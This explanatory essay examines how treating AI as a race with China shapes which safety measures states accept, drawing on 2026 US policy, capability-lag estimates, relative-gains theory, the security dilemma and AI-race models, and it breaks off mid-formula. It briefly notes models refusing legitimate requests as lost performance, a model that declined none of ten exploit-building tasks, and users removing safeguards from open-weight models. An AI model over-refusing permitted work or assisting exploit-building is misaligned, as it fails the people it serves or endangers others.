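# How treating AI as a contest over relative capability changes which safety measures states accept

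## Two ways for a state to judge an AI safety measure

Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems while their own companies compete to build them. The sharpest competition is between the United States and China. An AI safety measure is any rule, agreement or working practice meant to reduce the harm such a system can do, whether through misuse, by accident, or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A government can judge a measure by how much danger it removes or by how it affects the country's position against a rival, and the two judgments often differ.

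One possible safety measure is a mandatory test, under which no company may release a powerful model until a government agency has examined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, one still a discussion draft, that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

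A state that judges safety measures by the harm they prevent can easily justify testing a model before release, while someone can still act on the result. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2, the trained numbers that make a model work, so that anyone could download and run it. Three weeks later, the US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which reports that the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on flawed software. Users who run such a model on their own machines can also remove any safeguards it has.

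A state that judges safety measures by their effect on its lead over a rival will see the same test as lost time. The White House had this argument in May 2026 over a milder, voluntary scheme. The draft order would have given the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cyber and national security dangers, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," President Trump told reporters, and he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he issued a version that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause that bars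 reading the testing section as creating a mandatory licence.

Under the relative-capability framing, a state judges AI policy mainly by how it affects the state's position against a rival. The absolute-risk framing judges policy mainly by how much harm it prevents, whoever is ahead. Hardly any government uses only one framing, so the question is how much weight each gets. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found Washington and Beijing voicing worries about AI while racing to build more powerful models, and the May draft came from people who wanted both the tests and the lead.

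A government can want the lead in AI for the sake of safety, because it expects its rival to be careless and its own laws may not reach that rival. An American testing law, for example, would not have applied to a model that Z.ai released in China. An official who reasons this way should worry less about the lead once convinced that the rival takes equal care, while an official who values the lead for itself will still want it. It is hard to tell these officials apart by what they say in press conferences.

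### Who leads, and by how much

American companies lead by about three months, according to the newest estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) examined the strongest open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot. He looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a composite index of tests. As of 3 December 2026, that was 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

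Raschka's method would miss a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed. It also counts only models the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Other methods give a longer lead. CAISI runs its own tests and places old and new models on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On that scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, though its data run only to the end of 2025. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in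 *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in October.

Reported percentages make the race look nearly tied. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures compare test scores, which bunch together when the tests are easy for every strong model. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and the American model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index so that 60 percent of it rested on private tests or held-out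 answers, and the gap between the top model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12.

The lead appears to be three to eight months, though this leaves out models that companies have not released. The range matters because a 90-day test would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead but only a little over a third of an eight-month one. Even these figures overstate the effect of testing, because a company that waits 90 days to release a model keeps building the next one in the meantime. A 90-day delay on every release moves the whole schedule back by 90 days in total, not by another 90 days with each model. The company loses ground in research only if the wait deprives it of revenue or of what it would have learned from users.

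A few months can matter to a government for both economic and military reasons. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, according to Caixin Global. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five arguments about a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that does most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In it, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done at a computer, and would make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, pointed out in the same volume that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a lead in one is hard to separate from a lead in the other.

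The political scientist James Fearon argued that no AI advantage would let a state safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. He may well be right, but Karl Mueller explains in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

### Three measures and their costs

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and the alignment tax is the extra time, money, computing power or lost performance involved in making the system safe. The policy at issue is a rule or promise to accept this tax. CAISI's testing method illustrates part of it. To measure the full capabilities of American models, the testers used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, because those safeguards made the models refuse tasks. Each refusal of a legitimate request is lost performance. Accepting the tax reduces speed and quality but reveals few secrets.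 If only one side accepts it, that side loses ground to the other.

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, or a ceiling on it. A state can pause unilaterally, or only for as long as its rival does the same. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. He concedes that progress would continue beneath the ceiling, since developers would still find better data and algorithms. A pause is meant to slow development. How much relative position a state loses by pausing depends on who is ahead, and Finke thinks the signatories' incentives may depend on the size of the gap between the leading state and the next. A pause also reduces secrecy, because a state that wants proof of its rival's restraint must look inside the rival's data centres.

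An evaluation commitment is a promise to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and to act on the results or share them. A mandatory test, which is one such commitment, causes a delay of weeks, perhaps three months. It seriously compromises secrecy only when the tester is foreign. Vaynman and Volpe argue that checking an agreement on AI would mean intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets.

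That burden would probably fall unevenly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, which required no permission from Z.ai. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Mutual inspections of released models would therefore require the United States to reveal the kind of information that several Chinese developers have already made public. Both countries would have many secrets to protect in their unreleased and military systems.

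### What it means to accept a measure

A state can accept a measure by signing it, carrying it out, or letting others check its compliance. It can easily do one without the others, and rivalry affects each differently. Signing requires a state to give up almost nothing and may even embarrass the other side. Carrying out the measure slows the state down, and Finke observes that where no technical means of enforcement exists, the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage the state's reputation. Allowing inspections requires the state to give up some secrecy.

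Nuclear history contains examples of all three. States that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them. Finke calls this degree of outside control unprecedented for a voluntary agreement and attributes it to a strong shared belief in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. North Korea signed the same treaty and later announced its withdrawal, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

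It also matters who does the checking. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading American developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This is real acceptance of an outside check, but admitting a Chinese inspector would be a much larger step, and the auditor requirement is not evidence that the United States would take it.

### Two claims about rivalry

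On the simplest view, treating AI as a contest over relative capability makes states less willing to accept safety measures of any kind. The reason, as Brundage describes it in his chapter, is that fierce rivalry encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and he thinks this is already visible in the commercial sector. On this view, a government focused on the race will resent any measure that doesn't help it compete.

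The rival claim is that the framing lowers acceptance only of measures that burden the two sides unequally or that nobody can check, and that it has no effect on acceptance of other measures or even raises it. Vaynman and Volpe come close to this view. They expect ordinary arms control to fail for AI, but they think competition could push leading states and companies into a kind of cartel that enforces common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI.

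A little arithmetic shows where the two claims part. Let *c* be the ground a state gives up by adopting a measure, *r* the ground its rival gives up by doing the same, and *p* the probability that the rival really complies. The expected change in the state's position is then

*p* × *r* − *c*

Suppose, to take the worst case, that a 90-day test delays a country's progress by three months. If only one country adopts it, *r* is zero and that country loses three months relative to its rival. If both adopt it and each can verify the other's compliance, their relative position doesn't change. If both adopt it but the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, the first country expects to lose a month and a half. A government that cares more about position gives more weight to this expected change, which counts against the measure if it is negative, in its favor if it is positive, and not at all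 if it is zero. The conditional claim follows from this, but the simple claim holds only if some other factor is also involved.

Two things might be. Rivalry may itself lower *p*, because a government that sees a contest everywhere also expects cheating everywhere, and then even an even-handed bargain looks like a loss. And agreements take effort. A government absorbed in the race may have no objection to a harmless measure and still never get round to it. (The deeper question of why a rival's gain should count as a loss at all belongs to the theory of relative gains in international relations.)

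Both claims can be tested, provided that each measure's burdens and the means of checking compliance are established before anyone looks at what the state decided. Otherwise, any refusal could be explained away afterwards by calling the measure unequal. If governments in intense rivalry keep rejecting measures that impose small, equal burdens and are easy to check, and cite concern about the lead in AI as their reason, the conditional claim is wrong and the simple one looks right. If they adopt unequal or uncheckable measures about as readily as governments that care little about the race, both claims are wrong.

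The American order of 2026 is a first, fairly weak test. Trump refused one version, citing the American lead, and accepted another 12 days later, when the rival was the same and the gap was about the same. According to Axios, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had secured the shorter 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary over the objections of people who wanted it mandatory. The conditional claim predicts this result, since the version that passed was less burdensome than the one that failed. A defender of the simple claim can reply that rivalry had stripped the measure of most of its substance.

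The lead may not have been the real reason. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order cites need to compete with China* relays a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run AI companies, had pushed against the May draft along with Sacks.

Later events fit the simple claim less well. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about. That same month, Senate negotiators were drafting a power for the federal government to block unsafe AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, three proposals for such a power were before Congress, and China was about three months behind by the newest estimate. None of the proposals is law yet.

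## Why a rival's gain can count as a loss

A safety measure can leave two countries better off and still leave one further behind the other. International relations scholars have argued for decades, most actively around 1990, about whether a government should care about falling behind in this way. They were mostly thinking of trade rules and missiles, but much of the argument applies to AI.

Realists, who see conflict as the normal condition among states, start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their promises or come to their rescue. A country that grows faster than its neighbour today may be able to threaten it later, and the neighbour will have nobody to appeal to. Liberal institutionalists agreed that anarchy makes cooperation hard, but thought the main difficulty was cheating, which good institutions can reduce. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy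 and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood realism. He argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from an agreement compared with their rival, so a state may turn down a deal even when it trusts the other side to keep every promise.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", which means that they care less about getting ahead than about not falling behind. He wrote the value of an agreement to a state A, dealing with a state B, as

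U_A = V_A − k(V_B − V_A)

Here V_A is what A gets from the agreement, V_B is what B gets, and k is A's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. He thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between adversaries.

Suppose a testing rule for AI reduces the danger by an amount worth 5 to each side. It costs A 3, in delay and lost sales, and it costs B only 1. Then V_A is 2, V_B is 4, and

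U_A = 2 − k(4 − 2) = 2 − 2k

If k is 0, A accepts because the rule leaves it 2 better off. If k is 1, A is indifferent. If k is above 1, A refuses, even though the added safety would outweigh the burden of complying. Suppose the rule now burdens B by 2 more, for example by requiring it to test more of its models. V_B falls to 2, the gap disappears, and A accepts at any k.

This is an inefficient way to win A over, since B loses 2 and A gains no more than before. If B instead gave A 1 in compensation, both would gain 3, and A would again accept at any k. The gap doesn't have to close completely, because at k = 2, with A's gain still at 2, A accepts as long as B gains less than 3.

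Both sides receive the benefit of 5, so it cancels out of the gap, which depends on the costs alone. If the danger were greater and the rule were worth 13 to each side, the gap would still be 2, but A would now accept at any k below 5. A government that takes the danger more seriously can therefore accept a more unequal deal without caring any less about its rival. This is one reason to doubt that a contest over capability must crowd out safety altogether.

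The gap is another form of the change in position calculated earlier as *p* × *r* − *c*. If B is certain to comply, A's position changes by 1 − 3, or −2. Grieco's k sets how heavily that loss counts against the gain in safety.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in this account. The first is that the formula is milder than Grieco's prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. In Lieshout's example, one state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner to gain 60, so by Grieco's prose it must refuse. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout thought this made the formula a worse statement of realism, but it also seems to make it a more believable description of governments, which do sign uneven deals.

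His second complaint, which bears more on AI, is that Grieco paid too little attention to what happens if there is no deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that helps its partner far more than itself, because the alternative is worse. The benefit of an AI agreement likewise depends on what would happen without one, and officials disagree widely about that. Two governments could agree on every drawback of a testing rule and still put very different values on V_A, because only one of them expects an unregulated race to turn out fine.

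### What a third country changes

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), granted that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states. He found that they hinder it less when there are more than two, because a state that falls slightly behind its partner also moves ahead of every state that stayed out.

The testing rule's numbers can illustrate the mechanism, though Snidal's own model is more elaborate. Suppose a third state, C, takes no part in the deal and gets nothing from it, and A compares itself with the average of B and C. B gets 4 and C gets 0, so the average is 2, the same as A gets. There is no gap, so A accepts at any k. With more outsiders, A would get more than the average, and a government that cares intensely about its ranking would want the deal even more.

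In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof, meant to show that his central result did not depend on those assumptions.

Whichever side of that exchange was right, the result is less reassuring for AI than for trade, because averaging treats B and C as equally worrying, and Washington clearly watches Beijing more closely than anyone else. If A puts more than half the weight on B, the gap returns. If B's weight is three quarters, for example, the weighted average is 3, and A refuses the rule once k exceeds 2.

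The benefits of a trade deal go mostly to the countries that sign it, but if a testing rule prevents an AI catastrophe, every country benefits. C then gains the full 5 without having to comply with the rule. The others' average gain rises to 4.5, the gap becomes 2.5, and A now refuses at any k above 0.8, a lower threshold than when B was its only rival. An outsider that makes A more willing to accept a trade deal can therefore make it less willing to accept restraint on AI. The size of this effect depends on whether A regards C as a competitor. If C is years behind in AI, A can probably ignore it.

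### When a lead is dangerous

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead models states that want to do as well as they can for themselves over time. They worry about a rival gaining more only if it can later use that advantage to attack them. They refuse uneven deals when the losses from fighting are low enough to make war worthwhile, and accept them when those losses are too high.

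In an invented example, A and B each hold half of something worth 100. A war between equals would give each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole, and each point by which B outgains A adds five percentage points to B's chance. The testing rule puts B ahead by 2, which raises its chance to 60 percent. War is now worth 60 to B, minus the damage B would suffer in fighting. If that damage is more than 10, B does better to keep the 50 it has, and A can safely keep its gain of 2. If the damage is only 5, B attacks and A can expect 40 at most, so A would have done better to refuse the rule.

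On this view k depends on circumstances. It rises and falls with how easy it is to use force, so a government can reduce it by making itself harder to attack. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for caring about a gap. Prestige is probably one of them, since a state can mind coming second without fearing an attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, cites a study of the US-Soviet space race that gives prestige a leading role.

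Nuclear diplomacy fits Powell's argument fairly well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. In a study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They also argue that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then, neither could gain much from a modest lead. The comparison is imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty as well as to Cold War tension, and the later treaty mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers.

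In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller argues that the contrast between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, because any division of a good is relative. His example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. China therefore kept what it had, while India got less than it wanted. Miller counts this as a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed, but India still accepted the agreement. A country asked to freeze its AI development while it is behind would face a similar choice.

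Powell's reply makes the dispute over AI depend on what a lead would allow a state to do. At the nuclear level, it may allow very little. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that a defender facing an AI-planned first strike could deploy decoys, move weapons at random, cut command systems off from outside networks, and keep other means of delivery in reserve. The attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If he is right, a country with a secure nuclear force could fall some way behind in AI without risking conquest.

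Nuclear weapons are much less useful against smaller attacks. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might disrupt a rival's AI programme through hacking, sabotage or assassination, and that such attacks could stay covert, which makes it hard to threaten punishment. These attacks are also cheap. A government that expects them has a reason to fear a rival's lead, and a good reason to spend money protecting its data centres whether or not it signs any agreement.

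### The security dilemma

So far B has been a state that might attack if it got the chance, but a gap can cause trouble even if both states want only to be left alone. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them gather power to be safe. That makes other groups less safe, so they gather power too, and none of them ends up secure.

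The standard account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to increase its own security decrease the security of others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few such options. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and that navy unavoidably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

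Jervis used two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still chase the rabbit because he suspects that another will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so even a player who trusts the other is tempted to defect. If they play only once, both defect and do worse than if they had both cooperated.

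The problem governments face depends on which game AI resembles. If each government would most like everyone to take care, they mainly need reassurance that the others will. If each would most like to race ahead while its rival takes care, they also face temptation. Snidal found that concern about relative gains has much less effect when the underlying game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Treating AI as a contest over relative capability could push governments towards the second game, because a state that values its lead will most prefer that only its rival show restraint.

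Jervis gives an example of how an official's choice of which options to compare can skew the conclusion. In 1903 a British officer wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did. He reckoned that if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off, but would avoid the much worse result of Russia building alone. The balance therefore favoured the railway. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis. An AI policy memo that compares only "we lead" with "they lead" similarly leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back.

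Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while one that cannot must act at the first ambiguous sign. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb centred on how vulnerable the country was. Opponents of a crash programme believed its margin of safety was wide enough that even a Russian lead would not endanger it. Supporters believed that if Russia got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of Soviet progress.

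Much of the disagreement about AI safety measures is probably about whether a country that falls behind can catch up. An official who thinks the country could fall six months behind and recover will tolerate a 90-day test, while one who thinks the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system wins everything will consider even a shorter delay reckless.

### Four worlds

Jervis held that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence–defence balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. He put this partly in terms of money: whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Each question has two possible answers, so together they give four possible worlds.

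| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | First world: doubly dangerous | Second world: the dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | Third world: no dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Fourth world: doubly stable |

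In the first world, even a peaceful state has to behave like an aggressor, because striking first is its best protection. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. Leaders believed that attacking had a great advantage, saw little difference between offensive and defensive armies, and raced to mobilise once war seemed likely. The second world matches most of history. Armies can both attack and defend, but attacking is usually harder, so states can respond slowly and with some restraint.

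When two nuclear states keep the peace because each can destroy the other's cities, a state that builds a shield over its own cities threatens its rival, because it could then attack without fear of retaliation. Missiles on submarines are reassuring by comparison. They are little use for destroying the other side's submarine missiles, so each state can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. A good way of finding submarines would upset this. An AI system that could find them, or could reliably stop incoming missiles, would alarm a rival even if its owner sincerely regarded it as defensive.

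Jervis conceded that states may treat the number of missiles as a sign of power and will, and that if either side believes superiority matters, it will matter in a confrontation. But he argued that such beliefs can change, since allies and neutral countries took their ideas about the nuclear balance largely from the American debate. He doubted that others would have judged the superpowers by the size of their stockpiles if most American spokesmen had called extra missiles a waste of money. American politicians who announce that their country leads in AI may likewise help make that lead matter.

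#### Where AI falls

AI fairly clearly belongs in the top row of Jervis's table. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in an arms control "dead zone" because civilian and military AI overlap. A nuclear programme has recognisable infrastructure with a narrow purpose, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a customer service model or one that plans attacks. Vaynman and Volpe propose common standards that include verifiable watermarks, separate hardware and particular safety protocols for military systems. In Jervis's terms, they are trying to move AI to the bottom row.

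Even a safety technique can have military value. If it makes a model follow instructions more reliably, the model is less likely to do damage by accident, but it is also a better weapon. A rival that sees a government spend heavily on alignment cannot be sure whether the aim is to prevent accidents or to build better weapons.

Analysts disagree much more about the column. For a nuclear first strike, Fearon's list of countermeasures suggests that defence will hold, which puts AI in the second world. The answer is less certain for cyberattacks. A model that can build working attacks on flawed software can also help the software's owners find and fix the flaws. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the owners have missed, and the owners have to get every fix installed. Covert sabotage probably favours the attacker too. It therefore seems most reasonable to place AI in the second world for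 national survival and nearer the first for conflict below that level, though how long either will last is quite uncertain.

The disagreement arises partly because people mean different things by the same terms. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues did not ask contributors to share a definition of artificial general intelligence, of a race or of stability. Fearon writes chiefly about whether one great power could disarm another, but his greatest concern is that small groups could acquire weapons of mass destruction, a danger that a table about pairs of states does not capture. Hatz adds that most scholars in her review accept that AI competition could include an arms race in military applications, but decline to call the competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses all over the economy. That range of uses also makes it hard to assign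 AI a single offence–defence balance, as it does for electricity.

Contributors also disagree about whether the danger comes from power or from uncertainty. Sarah Kreps sees the risk in the long period before advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. The two views are partly compatible, but Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and states rushing to win rarely choose to be transparent.

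Beliefs about AI can make matters worse than the technology itself does. Mueller's point that leaders act on what they expect a rival to achieve applies most strongly to nuclear deterrence. AI may never make a disarming strike possible, but Brundage warns that a government could still feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

### Fear and opportunism

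Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), describes the spiral model, one of two rival accounts of how hostility grows. In this model, each state arms because it is afraid. It knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that the other side knows this too. When the other side arms in response, aggression seems to be the only explanation, so the first state arms further. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), reads the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. States with compatible goals can compete, and even go to war, when all of them are acting rationally.

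In the deterrence model, the other side really wants more than it has and is looking for weakness. It learns from concessions that pressure works. The usual example is Nazi Germany. Hitler met no military response when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and he gained part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. British and French restraint did not make him more moderate in either case.

The two models recommend opposite policies, and each can be right about a different rival. A frightened rival becomes more dangerous when met with firmness, and a greedy one when reassured. But both may buy the same weapons, so a rival's arms may not reveal its motives. Jervis warned that a heavily armed state may be an insecure one that would reduce its arms if conciliated and match any increase if confronted. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, by Evan Montgomery, offensive realists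 hold that states cannot know one another's motives, while defensive realists think a state can reveal its own by changing its military posture.

A government that is unsure can still do the sum. Let *q* be the probability that the rival only wants to be safe. If it does, restraint gains the government *a*. If it doesn't, restraint loses *b*. Restraint is worthwhile when

*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

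If *a* is 2 and *b* is 6, the government needs to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival is merely frightened. If a smaller or more easily reversible measure keeps *a* at 2 but lowers *b* to 1, it needs to be only a little over 33 percent sure. Hawks and doves on AI tend to argue about *q*, the probability that the rival is merely frightened. That is very hard to settle, and they might make more progress on *b*. It is small for a one-month test that a government can drop as soon as the rival cheats, but it may be very large for an open-ended halt to training, particularly if AI systems come to speed up the research that produces their successors, because a few lost months could then grow into a much larger gap.

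### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how badly a government can misjudge its relative position. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts judged in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting in 1959 of a factory that had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

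The missile gap was in America's favour. A National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961, which drew on photographs from the new Corona satellites, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. In 1958, analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could produce, and much of Washington had treated this as a forecast of how many it would produce. President Eisenhower had doubted all along that the Soviets were ahead, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. But the flights were secret and had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so he could neither publish the evidence nor be certain he was right.

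This is close to a perfect case of the spiral model. Khrushchev exaggerated because he was behind, his exaggeration frightened the Americans, and their build-up left him further behind. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference. The Kennedy administration knew within its first year that the missile gap was imaginary, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A programme that starts from a mistaken estimate can continue after the mistake is discovered, because by then contractors, commanders and members of Congress support it.

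Defenders of the deterrence model can reasonably reply that the Americans did not know in 1958 what they knew in 1961. The Soviet Union was a closed society and had tested a long-range missile first. American bombers sat on a limited number of exposed airfields, and a few hundred accurate missiles might have destroyed most of them on the ground. The United States risked losing a war if it underestimated the threat, whereas an overestimate would waste money. Some of the American response was also reassuring, such as the Polaris submarines, whose missiles could survive an attack but were poorly suited to a first strike.

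Khrushchev's behaviour also supports their case, because he used his supposed missile lead for more than defence. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, and he relied on the image of Soviet missile strength throughout the crisis that followed. If he did this with a lead he didn't have, it is reasonable to suspect that he would have gone further with a real one. This illustrates Powell's condition, in which a gap matters because the state ahead means to use it.

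The American mistake lasted as long as it did because nobody could check how many missiles the Soviets had. In AI, anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure it, which makes a wholly imaginary gap less likely. But unreleased models matter most for a sudden change of position, and each government knows almost as little about its rival's as Washington knew about Moscow's missiles in 1958. This time, a government could also make the opposite mistake and relax because the rival models it can see are months behind. Satellites settled the missile question without Soviet consent, but they can't show what an unreleased model can do by photographing the building that houses its servers.

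## How much safety a state chooses in a race

A government must decide how carefully to build its AI systems even when it cannot see how far its rival has progressed. Since 2013, researchers have studied that decision with formal models in which safety slows a competitor down and the fastest competitor usually wins. The models leave out most of politics, but they are useful because anyone can change one assumption at a time and see which conclusions depend on it.

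### Hostility and the leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most others build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

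A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Later papers use η for enmity, or *W* for winner's advantage. These are the same quantity, so *W* can replace all three symbols.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *W*). The laggard is indifferent when

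*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *W*), which gives *s* = Δ/*W*

When *W* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it took any more care, the laggard would cut corners to overtake it. When *W* is 0.5, the leader can choose a level as high as 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader can take more care because the teams mind losing less, not because either has become more afraid of a disaster.

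This is the simplest formal case for thinking that the relative-capability framing reduces safety. It also supports a common argument for racing, that a country with a long lead can be careful, because *s* also rises with Δ.

### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

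| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, µ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***W* = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| ***W* = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When µ is 1, the most skill can add to a team's score equals the most the team can gain by abandoning every precaution. When µ is 2, skill can add twice as much, so cutting corners matters less.

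In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, any close race is dangerous, even one between two strong teams. Sharing this information is therefore more dangerous than keeping it private in the bottom row, and safer in the middle row.

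These figures depend on the highest score winning every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the rest of the model for two states but let luck play a part. A state *i* facing a rival *j* expects

*s*ᵢ × Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − *W*) × *s*ⱼ × Pr(*j* wins)

and the chance of winning depends on how far its score is ahead:

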